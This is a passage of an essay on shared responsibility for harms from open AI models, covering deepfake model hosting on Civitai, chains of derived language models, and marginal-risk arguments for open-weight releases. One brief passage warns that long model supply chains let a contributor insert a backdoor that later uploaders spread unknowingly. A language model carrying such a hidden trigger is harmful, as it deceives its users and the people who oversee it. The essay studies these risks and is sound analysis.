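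Downloads were more spread out. The 100 most popular models accounted for about 1.43 million downloads, just under a tenth of the total, and the rest averaged roughly 390 each. Removing the most popular models would therefore have left most downloads unaffected.

Civitai let users post "bounties", or paid requests for a model or picture. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, examined 4,847 bounties posted between October 2023 and January 2025 and found 323 that asked for a real person, 289 of them for a woman. The most active fifth of the people making these requests posted about 56% of them. The researchers classed only 24 of the 323 as explicitly sexual, though a model commissioned for innocent pictures can later be used to make sexual ones. Bounties paid an average of five or six dollars, so money was probably not the main reason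 people filled them.

### A wrong to one person

If a stranger uses a model trained on a woman's photographs to make sexual pictures of her, he wrongs her, and he would wrong her just as much if no other such model existed. Showing this doesn't require Glover's principle of divisibility or Kagan's calculation of expected harm, because there are no tiny effects to add up.

It is less obvious whether the wrong begins when someone trains the model, makes a picture or shares it. In *Limits and Possibilities for “Ethical AI” in Open Source* (Widder, Nafus and colleagues, 2022), a contributor to a deepfake project says that making such pictures is acceptable as long as nobody else sees them, because the harm comes from the subject or other people finding out. But most people think that a man who films his neighbour through a hidden camera wrongs her even if she never learns of it, and making a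 realistic fake seems close to that.

Models meant only for respectable pictures are harder to judge. A cartoonist might use one to mock a head of government, and few people think satire needs its target's consent. But someone else could use the same file to make sexual pictures, and the person who uploads it can't control how others use it.

When several people have uploaded models of the same actress, each can again use the but-for excuse and say that his own model made no difference. Deleting one model does little to protect her, since anyone can use the others. But the uploaders are in the position of Parfit's two gunmen rather than Sinnott-Armstrong's driver, because any one of these models is enough to wrong her fully once somebody uses it, while a single drive could never noticeably warm the planet.

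### Tools, tutorials and an audience

The other harm is that sexual pictures of real people have become easy to make, which puts many more people at risk. This took base models, add-ons, instructions, places to store the files and people who wanted the results, so no single model caused it.

In *It Takes a Forum*, Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues (2026) collected 282,154 comments from the anonymous forum 4chan and 78,308 submissions from Reddit, dated June to November 2025, and labelled what people were doing in them. On 4chan they found 156 LoRA files for making pictures of 141 female celebrities. On Reddit they found links to 54 commercial apps that "nudify" a photograph. They also identified "educators", who write guides, recommend files and help beginners when something goes wrong. Educators were linked to 56.3% of the cases in which a newcomer became a creator.

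A link of this kind doesn't show that the newcomer would have failed without help. Many guides are available, so a beginner who missed one might well have found another. Each guide may therefore be nearly redundant while the guides together make a large difference, which is the problem of small contributions again. The harm also reaches people no uploader had in mind. Medeiros and colleagues cite reports of students using nudifying tools on classmates at nearly 90 schools in 28 countries since 2023.

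Wagner and Cetinić collected more than 40 million pictures and 230,000 models from Civitai for *Perpetuating misogyny with generative AI* (2026). They argue that customising models in this way also makes harm to women seem normal. This normalising effect is the hardest part of the case to measure. If they are right about it, it is also the part most like emissions, since one more picture hardly changes what people regard as normal.

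### Answering for other people's choices

The user, not the uploader, decides to make the picture. Hart and Honoré held that a free and deliberate act by another person normally ends the chain of causes, so a shop that sold a kitchen knife did not cause the stabbing. An uploader could use the same reasoning to argue that the user alone caused the harm.

According to theories of complicity, people in such cases can still be responsible for their part in someone else's wrong.

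In *Complicity* (2000), the philosopher Christopher Kutz argues that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, whatever difference their own part makes. His main example is the Allied firebombing of Dresden in 1945. So many aircraft took part that one crew more or less would hardly have changed the result. But each crew meant to do its share of a joint attack, so on his view each is accountable for the whole attack, even if the airmen didn't want anybody to die.

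Kutz's view fits the forum educator well, since someone who helps a beginner make sexual pictures of an actress intends to take part in making them. It is a poor fit for the company that released the base model, because the company shares no such project with the user. Kutz recognised that people who merely pollute the same air are a difficult case for his view, since they aren't doing anything together.

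Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013) requires less for complicity. People can be complicit if they knowingly contribute to a wrong, even if they don't share its purpose. How much blame they deserve depends on how bad the wrong is, how freely and knowingly they acted, and how much their act contributed. They deserve more blame if they share the wrongdoer's purpose. A contribution can count even if it turned out not to be needed, as long as it might have been needed.

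Lepora and Goodin also allow that complicity is sometimes justified. After the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, aid agencies fed refugees in camps that the killers controlled, knowing that the killers took some of the aid. The agencies contributed to something terrible, but leaving might have been worse for the refugees. A company that releases an image model could make a similar defence by pointing to the artists and designers who use it. It would then have to show that the benefits were large enough and that it couldn't have provided them more safely, rather than simply deny responsibility for misuse.

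### Eleven people who worked on a deepfake project

Widder and colleagues asked contributors to an open-source project how they saw their responsibilities. The project's software replaces one person's face with another's in a video, and the study predates most of the models described above. Project leaders let Widder recruit through their chat server, and he interviewed eleven people, mostly for about an hour. All were men, and they had worked on the project for a median of two years as developers, testers, moderators or users.

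The interviewees gave several reasons for thinking that misuse was not their responsibility, or that they could do nothing about it:

- The project's licence lets anyone use the code for any purpose. If the developers added a filter, someone could remove it, and users might all move to a copy whose managers had no ethical rules.
- The technology was coming anyway. The original face-swapping program was already in wide circulation, and competing projects would continue if this one closed.
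- The software is only a tool. Interviewees compared it to paint and to the picture editor Photoshop, whose makers nobody blames for an offensive picture.
- Some thought that more deepfakes would be a good thing, because people would learn not to believe every video they see.

The first reason is weaker than it looks, since the leaders chose the licence. One interviewee also thought built-in restrictions would put off many of the people who want pornography, because they care about the result and have little interest in how the software works. A filter may therefore stop most people even if experts can remove it. The last reason does little to address the harm to the women in the videos, because viewers who know that a sexual video is fake can still enjoy it at the victim's expense.

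The contributors acted as though they had some responsibility. The project published a statement against unethical uses, and its leaders refused to help people who wanted to make pornography and banned some of them. They did this partly for practical reasons, because Google had removed the project from its search results and the code-hosting site GitHub had put it behind a login page. One leader said he sometimes learned of pornographic uses from crash reports, and tried not to look because the reports helped him improve the software. On Lepora and Goodin's account, that admission matters a good deal because he had evidence of specific misuse and kept improving the tool for everyone, including the people misusing it.

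Eleven volunteers from one project can't represent everyone who does such work, and contributors elsewhere may be less troubled. Widder and colleagues chose this project because its leaders were unusually willing to discuss ethics, and the interviewees described a rival project whose page linked directly to a pornographic website.

### The developer, the uploader, the host and the user

The user who makes a sexual picture of someone without their consent is the main wrongdoer. Other people's help does not reduce the user's blame because, as Parfit argued, blame is not a fixed quantity to be divided among them.

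The comparison with Photoshop is a weak defense for uploaders, because Photoshop has countless honest uses, while a model of one woman is made specifically to produce images of her. An uploader may not want anyone to abuse the model, but has still made a tool for depicting her and shared it publicly under her name. Uploaders who say that a model is meant for sexual pictures are complicit on both accounts. Fans who upload an ordinary likeness may share no purpose with the people who abuse it. On Lepora and Goodin's view, these fans' blame depends largely on whether they knew, or should have known, what downloaders do with such files.

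Before 2025, Civitai's rules banned sexual pictures of real people on the site but did not clearly ban the models that could make them, so an uploader could comply by choosing non-sexual sample pictures. Hugging Face banned content published without the consent of the people it represented, but acted mainly on complaints. Both companies could have searched their own sites for names and tags, much as the researchers did. Civitai had also shown that it could enforce a rule. Hawkins and colleagues report that it blocked 400 attempts to upload models for generating child sexual abuse material, and they found no models designed for realistic pictures of children.

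The developer of a base model is less directly involved in each wrong but contributes to far more of them. Uploads of celebrity models jumped in August 2024, when Black Forest Labs released Flux. By December, 44.3% of the new Flux add-ons examined on Civitai depicted real people. People had already used Stable Diffusion in similar ways for two years, so the company had good reason to expect this.

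It is less clear what the developer could have done. Hawkins and colleagues suggest removing explicit pictures from the training data, but they doubt that this would achieve much when fine-tuning is so easy. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) likewise conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so developers can only hope to make the process laborious. Developers can do even less after release. When Stability AI banned the use of its models for sexually explicit pictures from 31 July 2025, Civitai withdrew the company's core models from its own picture generator (*Update on Stability AI Acceptable Use Policy Change*, 2025), but neither company could stop people from using the copies on their home computers.

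With so many parties involved, even conscientious contributors may not know what they are responsible for. Kang, Lin and Hwang (2026), in *Policy or Community?*, interviewed 19 people in the United States who make and share image models. The interviewees were unsure how to divide responsibility among themselves, the developers whose models they start from and the people who use the results. Their sense of their obligations came more from other hobbyists than from the sites' written policies.

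### Civitai's ban

Civitai tightened its rules in stages. In August 2024 it banned bounties for pictures or models of real people, but Ghosh and colleagues found that such requests continued. In April 2025 it stopped creators from earning money from content depicting real people and made that content harder to find, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. On 22 May 2025 it announced that it would remove all models and pictures of real people, including innocent ones.

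Civitai's ban on models depicting real people came about two weeks after Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt publicised the findings of *Dramatic rise in publicly downloadable deepfake image generators* (2025) on 7 May, but the study was probably not the main cause. Civitai explained in its *Policy Update* (2025) that the ban was required for talks with payment companies to continue, and also mentioned new laws in the United States and Europe. 404 Media reported in *Civitai, Site Used to Generate AI Porn, Cut Off* that the site was about to lose its credit card processor and that card payments would stop on 23 May. The payment companies had not made, hosted or used any of the models, but they could pressure Civitai into banning them, which complaints from individual women had failed to do.

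Users had warning and began copying the models. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes an organised effort that moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, about a seventh of the number Hawkins and colleagues had counted.

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, searched eight sites for models available by 31 May 2026 that their makers openly advertised for purposes the sites restrict. They found 23,947, of which only 935 were for depicting real people. This doesn't show that the number fell from 34,439 to 935, because Wang and colleagues searched for 99 keywords, while Hawkins and colleagues collected everything under one tag. Uploaders also have more reason to disguise their models after a ban. The ban probably made such models much harder to come across, but the two studies can't show by how much.

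A small number of people can undo a removal. On one archive site, 997 harmful models of all kinds were still available after Civitai had taken them down. The researchers traced backup files on Hugging Face for 2,099 of the archive's models and found that just 424 accounts had uploaded all of those files. Emissions fall if most drivers stop driving, even though a few carry on, but a few archivists can keep nearly all the models available even if most uploaders delete their files.

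Bans are still useful, because an archive that a determined person can find is less dangerous than a popular website with a search box and a "Celebrity" tag. After a ban, someone who restores a deleted model of a woman may be the only reason that strangers can still use it, which suggests that this person bears more responsibility than one of many people whose uploads each make little difference.

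### Laws that reach the maker of a tool

Most legislation first targeted the people who publish pictures. In the United States, the Take It Down Act of May 2025 makes it a crime to publish intimate pictures of someone, including realistic fakes, without their consent. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that users who post them can go to prison. Skadden's *‘Take It Down Act’ Requires Online Platforms To Remove Unauthorized Intimate Images* (2025) adds that the Act covers some threats to publish, and that since 19 May 2026 websites built around users' content have had to remove such pictures when they receive a valid request. Because these duties concern pictures and a LoRA file is not one, someone who uploads only the file appears to fall outside them.

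Since February 2026 it has been an offence in England and Wales to create a fake intimate image of an adult without consent, or to ask someone else to create one, even if nobody shares it. Medeiros and colleagues argue that even laws against making such images do not deter the people who distribute the tools.

Lawmakers have started to respond to that complaint. The bill that became Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026 included an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator designed for child sexual abuse material, and ministers said in December 2025 that they would also ban tools for nudifying adults. In California, a law in force since January 2026 lets victims sue people who knowingly facilitate, or recklessly assist, the making and disclosure of sexual fakes. This law is closer to Lepora and Goodin's idea of complicity than to Kutz's, because a defendant can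 be liable without sharing the wrongdoer's aim. The European Union's AI Act also applies to companies that provide image generators, but Hawkins and colleagues describe a duty to make AI-generated pictures identifiable, which does little for a person depicted in a sexual fake.

An offence that depends on what a tool was designed for would cover the maker of a nudifying app but would normally not cover the developer of a general image model. A typical model of a celebrity's likeness falls between these cases. One hobbyist supplies a model of a female celebrity's face, another supplies a model that can draw nudity, and a user runs the two together. The user can then make intimate pictures of her even if neither hobbyist designed a model for that purpose.

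## Language models altered by a chain of contributors

A model of a celebrity's face usually has two makers, the company that released the base model and the hobbyist who trained the add-on. A language model often passes through more hands before anyone uses it. One group trains it and another fine-tunes it. Somebody else may merge it with other models or compress it to fit on a home computer, and a company may then run it for paying customers. If a customer uses it to do harm, all these contributors played some part, though most have never been in touch with one another.

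### One model and its descendants

A well-documented example begins with Qwen2.5-32B, a model with about 32 billion parameters that the Qwen team at the Chinese company Alibaba released in September 2024. The team trained its Qwen2.5 models on up to 18 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), which few organisations could afford to do. It published this model under Apache 2.0, a licence that lets people alter and reuse the files for almost any purpose.

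Another Chinese company, DeepSeek, then fine-tuned Qwen's model on examples of reasoning generated by its own much larger model, R1. DeepSeek released the result under the similarly permissive MIT licence. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B* gives the release date as 20 January 2025.

Others built on DeepSeek's version. 360ZhiNao fine-tuned it further in mathematics, programming and science to make *TinyR1-32B-Preview* (2025), which nearly matches R1 in mathematics with about a twentieth of the parameters. FuseAI's *FuseO1-Preview* is a set of merges. Merging combines the weights of several models into one, for instance by averaging them, and needs little or no further training. One of FuseAI's merges combines DeepSeek's fine-tune, QwQ and Sky-T1, all of which descend from Alibaba's Qwen2.5.

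Other people made the model smaller through quantization, a form of compression that stores each parameter less precisely. DeepSeek's version uses two bytes for each of its 32.8 billion parameters and takes up about 66 gigabytes. At half a byte each, the parameters need only about 16 gigabytes, and LM Studio's *deepseek-r1-distill-qwen-32b* runs on a computer with 19 gigabytes of memory. A user named Valdemardi published another half-byte copy, *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B-AWQ*, and labelled it Apache 2.0, which was the licence of Qwen's model, not DeepSeek's.

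People who did not want to run the model themselves could soon rent it. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to companies running models, has a listing dated nine days after the release (*DeepSeek*, 2025). DeepInfra charges 7.5 cents per million input tokens for a compressed version (*DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B*). The chipmaker NVIDIA also offers the model, with a notice that NVIDIA neither owns nor developed it. Customers have to accept NVIDIA's terms, and NVIDIA also refers them to the MIT and Apache licences.

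This was one branch of a larger family. On one count, people had made 285 models directly from Qwen's Qwen2.5-32B: 129 fine-tunes, 71 compressed copies, 66 merges and 19 small add-ons. Some of these had descendants of their own. For example, a user called rombodawg published a fine-tune called *Rombos-LLM-V2.5-Qwen-32b*, and by December 2024 other people had made 21 models from it.

### How long the chains are

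*Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) reconstructs such family trees for the 1.86 million models then on Hugging Face, using uploaders' records of each model's parent. One example is IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 146 descendants over five generations. Its eighteen children were thirteen compressed copies and five fine-tunes. Only two of the fine-tunes had children, so nearly all the later models came through two people's work.

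Most chains are short. Laufer and colleagues counted 191,072 links from a parent model to a fine-tuned child, 40,922 from grandparent to grandchild, and 10,965 from great-grandparent to great-grandchild. So about 21% of the fine-tuned models with a known parent also had a known grandparent, and about 6% had a known great-grandparent. But a few chains were nearly 40 generations deep.

These figures probably understate the true lengths. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025) found that fewer than 30% of the models on Hugging Face had a named parent. Some of the rest are new, but others are descendants whose makers didn't say where they came from. The trees also trace only weights. DeepSeek's R1 generated the material that turned Qwen's model into a reasoning model, but such a tree would not show R1 as a parent.

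Far fewer contributors make the base models at the top of the trees. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, tracked about 1,500 leading open language models and the models people derived from them. In February 2026, 69% of new derivatives started from a Qwen model, up from 1% in January 2024. Qwen models had 942 million downloads by March 2026, including automated tests and repeat downloads. A decision by Alibaba, which develops Qwen, can therefore affect much of what thousands of other people make.

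### What changes along the way

A derived model keeps much of its parent's ability. In *Can a Crow Hatch a Falcon?*, Tamura, Yano and colleagues (2025) predicted how well 2,934 models would do on standard tests. Accounting for which models descended from which raised the correlation between predicted and actual results by up to 7 to 10 percentage points.

The conditions and explanations attached to a model are passed on less reliably. Laufer and colleagues found that about 15% of derived models had a different licence from their parent, usually a looser one. Google's Gemma licence, for example, forbids certain uses, including pornography, and requires anyone who distributes an altered model to include the agreement. Models derived from Gemma that changed licence most often moved to Apache 2.0 or MIT, neither of which restricts how a model may be used. Laufer and colleagues suggest that developers'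 preference for openness outweighs their fear of legal action. Carelessness may also explain some of the changes, since someone who mislabels a compressed copy, as Valdemardi did, gains little by it.

Documentation also gets shorter as models are modified, with a parent model's description on average about twice as long as its child's. About 30% of derived models had descriptions that were at least partly machine-written. Estimates of how many models have any description differ. Laufer and colleagues found one for 67% of models, while Horwitz and colleagues found none for more than 60%. Hugging Face did not grow nearly enough between the two studies to explain the gap, so the two teams probably counted differently.

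A contributor can also add something harmful that later contributors don't notice. Casper and colleagues warn that long supply chains give a single person more opportunity to insert a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. Someone who compresses such a model and uploads it would unknowingly spread the backdoor.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980, when writing about public officials. So many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in "Accountability in a Computerized Society" (1996). A person is normally to blame only if they caused the harm and were at fault. In a large project, the person who caused the harm may not be the one at fault. For example, the programmer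 whose line of code caused an accident may not have made the decisions that allowed it to happen.

Nissenbaum's main example was the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987, killing several of them. The software had errors, but the manufacturer had also reused old code, tested it poorly and left out the mechanical safety locks that earlier machines had. Hospital staff had grown used to obscure error messages and carried on despite them. She thought the danger was that people would stop looking for those at fault once they saw that no single person had caused the accident. Her remedies included clearer standards of good practice and strict liability for defective software sold to the public.

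She also complained that software companies claimed ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. The makers of open-weight models have gone further by giving the product away. Under both the Apache and MIT licences, the files come without any warranty.

Jennifer Cobbe, Michael Veale and Jatinder Singh extended this analysis in "Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains" (2023). Most of the people who built the Therac-25 worked for one manufacturer, which had managers and records that investigators could examine. In an AI supply chain, separate organisations each provide a part, and no one is in charge of the whole. A company may know its own suppliers and customers but know little about who is two or three steps away. Cobbe and colleagues call the limit of this knowledge the company's accountability horizon.

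They were mainly concerned with AI that companies sell as a service over the internet, where each company has a contract with the next and can cut it off. With open-weight models, there is often no such contract and no way to cut anyone off. DeepSeek could find out where Qwen's model came from, but Alibaba needn't know who DeepSeek's users are or what they are doing. Contributors can usually trace the chain much further back than forward, so those who had the most influence on a model may know the least about its use.

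### Cheaper fine-tuning

Chan, Bucknall and colleagues (2023) gave an early warning about such chains in *Hazards from Increasingly Accessible Fine-Tuning of Downloadable Foundation Models*. They distinguished two ways fine-tuning was becoming more accessible. Some methods reduced the computing resources it required. LoRA, for example, had cut the number of parameters that needed training in one large model about 10,000-fold, and combining it with quantization reduced the memory required 15-fold. Other methods let people divide the work. Volunteers might train a model together on scattered computers, or one person might fine-tune a model for a language, another might fine-tune it for a task, and someone might then merge the two versions.

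Chan and colleagues expected cheaper fine-tuning to increase misuse. If a model's guidance makes a chemical attack easier while the gain from succeeding stays the same, more small groups that want to carry one out will find it worth trying. Cheaper fine-tuning also helps defenders, but they thought attackers would benefit more on balance. They acknowledged that the models of 2023 did not seem useful for chemical attacks.

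Chan and colleagues worried that cost sharing would make oversight harder. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes experts and money, and it is difficult to make a loose group of contributors pay for it, especially if they are anonymous. Chan and colleagues did not discuss how to divide the blame, but their argument implies that if ten people each do a tenth of the work, each has less reason to feel responsible for testing the result.

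Later evidence supports the prediction about cost better than the one about sharing. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) examined the most popular models on Hugging Face. The table gives the percentage of downloads that went to models made with each method.

| Method | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | 1.1 | 3.8 | 12.2 |
| Low-cost fine-tuning, such as LoRA | 6.1 | 6.5 | 8.8 |
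| Merging | 3.8 | 1.4 | 1.3 |

Merging is the closest of these to the cost sharing that Chan and colleagues had in mind. Its share has fallen, but it is still more common among language models than elsewhere. Horwitz and colleagues found it about 35 times more common there than among models that handle images.

Chan and colleagues said less about people who mostly repackage other people's models. In Longpre and colleagues' data, three organisations that do this accounted for over 22% of downloads of models less than a year old. They include LM Studio's community and mlx-community, which converted DeepSeek's model for Apple computers. These organisations do little or no training, but many users might never have run the models without them.

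Chan and colleagues expected cheap fine-tuning to help speakers of minority languages adapt models for themselves. Some have done so, but Laufer and colleagues found that derived models usually list fewer languages than the models they were built from and drift strongly towards English. None of these studies measured misuse, so they don't show whether cheaper fine-tuning has led to more attacks.

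### Five contributors to one break-in

Lawyers, computer scientists and economists have devised methods for working out each contributor's part in a joint result, and a small invented case shows how much these methods differ.

Suppose an intruder uses a language model to break into a hospital's network. One company made the base model, and somebody else fine-tuned it to find flaws in software. The intruder rents a machine that can hold only compressed copies of the model, so he runs two, each uploaded by a different person. Both find the same way in. The break-in needed the base model, the fine-tuning, the machine's host and at least one of the copies. The intruder is plainly guilty, so the calculation covers only the other five people and companies.

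Under the but-for test, a contributor caused the break-in only if it would not have happened without their contribution. The base model's developer, the fine-tuner and the host all meet this test. Neither uploader does, just as neither of Parfit's two gunmen does, because the break-in would still have happened with only one of the two copies.

The legal scholar Richard Wright developed the **NESS test** in the 1980s from an idea of Hart and Honoré's. Under this test, an act is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set, meaning a group of conditions that were actually present and together enough for the harm. The base model, the fine-tune, the host and the first copy form such a set. Without the first copy, the other three are not enough, so the first copy is a cause. The second copy is a cause for the same reason, because it forms a sufficient set with the same three. Those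 three are necessary in both sets, so all five contributions are causes. An uninvolved person is not a cause, because any sufficient set that includes them is still sufficient without them.

**The degree of responsibility.** The NESS test gives only a yes or no. In 2004 Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern, two computer scientists, proposed a measure that allows for degrees. They count the fewest other things that would have to change before a contributor passed the but-for test. If that number is k, the contributor's degree of responsibility is 1/(1 + k). In an election won by 11 votes to 0, five other voters would have to switch sides before any one winning vote became decisive, so each voter's degree is 1/6. In the break-in, the base model, the fine-tune and the host already pass the but-for test, so k is 0 and each has a degree of 1. Each of the two copies would pass if the other were absent,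 which is one change, so each has a degree of 1/2.

**The Shapley value.** These degrees add up to 4, so they are not shares of a whole. In 1953 the economist Lloyd Shapley published a way to calculate shares, originally for dividing the gains when people cooperate. The five contributions are treated as arriving one at a time, and the one that makes the break-in possible gets the credit. Each contribution's share is the fraction of all possible orders in which it gets the credit. There are 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 orders. The first copy gets the credit only if the base model, the fine-tune and the host have all arrived and the second copy has not. The first copy must therefore come fourth and the second copy last, which happens in 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 orders, so the first copy's share is 6/120, or 0.05. The second copy's share is the same. The other three contributions have interchangeable roles,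 so they split the remaining 108 orders equally, and each gets 36/120, or 0.3.

| Contributor | But-for test | NESS test | Degree of responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.3 |
| Fine-tune | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.3 |
| Host | Yes | Yes | 1 | 0.3 |
| First copy | No | Yes | 1/2 | 0.05 |
| Second copy | No | Yes | 1/2 | 0.05 |

The measures suit different purposes. A court dividing damages would need shares that add up to 1, as Shapley values do. If blame is not a fixed quantity, as Parfit argues, the figures need not add up to any particular total. The degree of responsibility fits that view better, because one contributor's degree of 1 doesn't reduce anyone else's.

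### What the numbers leave out

All four measures concern causation. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) recommend the NESS test for deciding who caused a harm, but they treat causation as only a first condition for moral blame. They also warn against singling out the person causally closest to the harm, who may have had little control over it.

Blame depends heavily on what a contributor knew. The company that made the base model may never have heard of the fine-tune, while the host may have ignored three complaints about this customer, yet both score 0.3. To account for knowledge, Chockler and Halpern proposed a second measure, the degree of blame, which averages a person's degree of responsibility over the situations that the person thought possible before acting. In a firing squad of ten where only one rifle is loaded and nobody knows which, the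 marksman who fires the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

Suppose the first uploader thought there was a 1 in 100 chance that someone would use her copy in a break-in, and an even chance that the other copy would be running at the same time. Her degree of blame would be 0.01 × (½ × 1 + ½ × ½) = 0.0075. If she had been certain about the break-in but not about the other copy, it would be 0.75, a hundred times higher. The measure depends on what the uploader believed, so someone who deliberately avoided asking what people did with her files would get a low score. It would be fairer to use what a careful person in her position would have believed.

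Even this improved measure does not account for intent. One person might fine-tune a model to help hospitals find flaws in their own networks, and another might advertise the same model to criminals. If both expected the same amount of misuse, they would get the same score, although on most accounts of complicity the second person deserves more blame.

The scores also cover only past contributions. The host and the maker of the base model have equal scores, even though after the break-in the host can close the intruder's account, while the maker can do almost nothing about the copies already in circulation.

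The Shapley value also depends heavily on whom we choose to list as contributors. If we add the intruder as a sixth contributor whose part was necessary, the base model's share falls from 0.3 to about 0.23, although its maker did nothing differently. If we leave the intruder out and suppose that one person uploaded both copies, there are four necessary contributors with a share of 0.25 each. That person's share is two and a half times the combined share of the two separate uploaders.

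Alternatives that nobody used also affect the shares. Suppose a second host would have rented the intruder a machine if the first had refused. If we count the second host as a contributor, the first host's share drops from 0.3 to about 0.07, and the base model's and the fine-tune's rise to about 0.37 each. The second host also gets 0.07, although it did nothing. This happens because the Shapley value depends on what each combination of contributors could have done, regardless of what actually happened. The NESS test would exclude the second host because it considers only conditions that were actually present. This complication is realistic, since several companies offered DeepSeek's model at once.

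It is also unclear how far up the chain the list of contributors should go. In DeepSeek's case it would presumably include Alibaba, but R1 also supplied the training examples, and millions of people wrote the text that Alibaba's model learned from. Most of them could not have known that they were contributing to an AI model. Some laws draw a line for people who modify models based on how much compute they used, but none of the four measures can be used to draw such a line, because each requires a list of contributors first.

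## Successive open-weight releases and marginal risk

DeepSeek's fine-tune could not have existed without Qwen's model, but companies that train their own base models depend on each other much less. Every few months one of them publishes a new open-weight model, often a little more capable than the previous best. If someone later uses the new model in an attack, the developer can reply that people could already download one nearly as good. The developer is then appealing to marginal risk, the risk that one model adds to a stated baseline.

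### What a release adds

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, defined marginal risk as the extent to which open models increase the risk of deliberate misuse beyond that from closed models or older technology, such as web search. At the time, people debating whether developers should publish weights at all often pointed to alarming things that open models could do. Kapoor and colleagues thought these examples proved little. For instance, an open language model can give accurate information about viruses that could start a pandemic, but people can also find such information on the internet.

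They proposed six steps for assessing any kind of misuse:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist, such as spam filters or criminal laws.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk in spite of those defences.
5. Consider how easily new defences could deal with the increase.
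6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

They then checked seven earlier studies against these steps and found the analysis incomplete in six. Those six studies could not establish by themselves that open models had made things worse, though this didn't show that open models were safe.

Kapoor and colleagues found that the marginal risk was considerable for sexual pictures of real people, because fine-tuned models had made them much easier to produce. They judged the marginal risk low for finding flaws in software, because attackers had used automated tools for years and there was no evidence that any had automated the work with an open model.

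The conclusion about software has held up poorly. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, could turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. It did this for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Kapoor and colleagues had expected marginal risk to change as models and defences improved, so the result is a reason to repeat the assessment rather than abandon the method.

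The method probably appealed to people because it requires evidence and doesn't blame developers for dangers that the internet had already created. In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a review that governments commissioned after the 2023 AI Safety Summit, described a "high-level consensus" in favour of judging openness by marginal risk. But Kapoor and colleagues had warned that their framework alone could not determine whether to release a model, since it provides no way to weigh the added risk against the added benefits.

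### Two baselines

A model's marginal risk depends on the baseline it is compared with. Alaga and Chen (2025), in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*, describe two baselines that developers often confuse. A pre-AI baseline excludes modern AI systems, for example by allowing only the technology of 2023. A post-AI baseline includes the most dangerous models already available.

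Suppose that a group planning a biological attack would have a 1% chance of success with 2023 technology, a 4% chance with the best existing open model and a 5% chance with a new one. The new model's marginal risk is 4 percentage points relative to 2023 technology (the pre-AI baseline) and 1 point relative to the best existing open model (the post-AI baseline). Both figures are correct, but a developer that reports only the second makes its model sound much less dangerous.

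Alaga and Chen reviewed developers' safety policies and found them inconsistent about which baseline they use. They worry most about a drift towards post-AI baselines, under which every model can look safe while the total risk becomes unacceptable. They recommend that developers state their baseline, disclose more about what makes a model risky, and prepare to reduce total risk before it gets too high.

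### Ten releases that all pass

Suppose developers follow a rule that each release may raise the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack by at most 2 percentage points from its level just before the release. The chance starts at 1%. Ten developers then release models one after another, and each model adds 1.5 points.

| Release | Chance before | Chance after | Added to latest baseline | Added to original baseline |
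|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1% | 2.5% | 1.5 points | 1.5 points |
| 2nd | 2.5% | 4% | 1.5 points | 3 points |
| 5th | 7% | 8.5% | 1.5 points | 7.5 points |
| 10th | 14.5% | 16% | 1.5 points | 15 points |

All ten releases pass, and together they add 15 points. The rule fails because each release raises the baseline for the next one, even though everyone has been honest, followed the rule and measured correctly.

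If the baseline stayed at 1%, the second release would break the limit. Keeping the baseline fixed is safer but arguably unfair, because the second developer's model adds the same amount of risk as the first and fails only because it came later. Late developers would be much like countries that industrialised after others had used up most of the carbon budget.

The blog post *marginal risk is bs* points out that a single developer can exploit the moving baseline too. A model that adds 6 points of risk at once would fail a marginal risk test, but the developer could reach the same level through four releases that add 1.5 points each. Limiting how fast each company may add risk would stop this, but the total would still grow with the number of companies. If ten companies each add one point a month, the risk rises by ten points a month. The limit would have to cover all the companies together,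 and someone would have to divide it among them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) still describes marginal risk as one way to assess open models, but warns that small increases in risk from successive releases can compound into a large total increase, even if each looks acceptable. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls it "a slippery slope, and bad risk management policy" to make open releases depend on comparisons with earlier ones.

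Some older industries make marginal comparisons without this problem. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) mentions a principle in European transport regulation that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state of the art. Such a rule allows no increase in risk, so increases cannot accumulate. New trains also usually replace old ones, whereas a new open model adds to the earlier models people have already downloaded.

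### Why judge at the margin at all?

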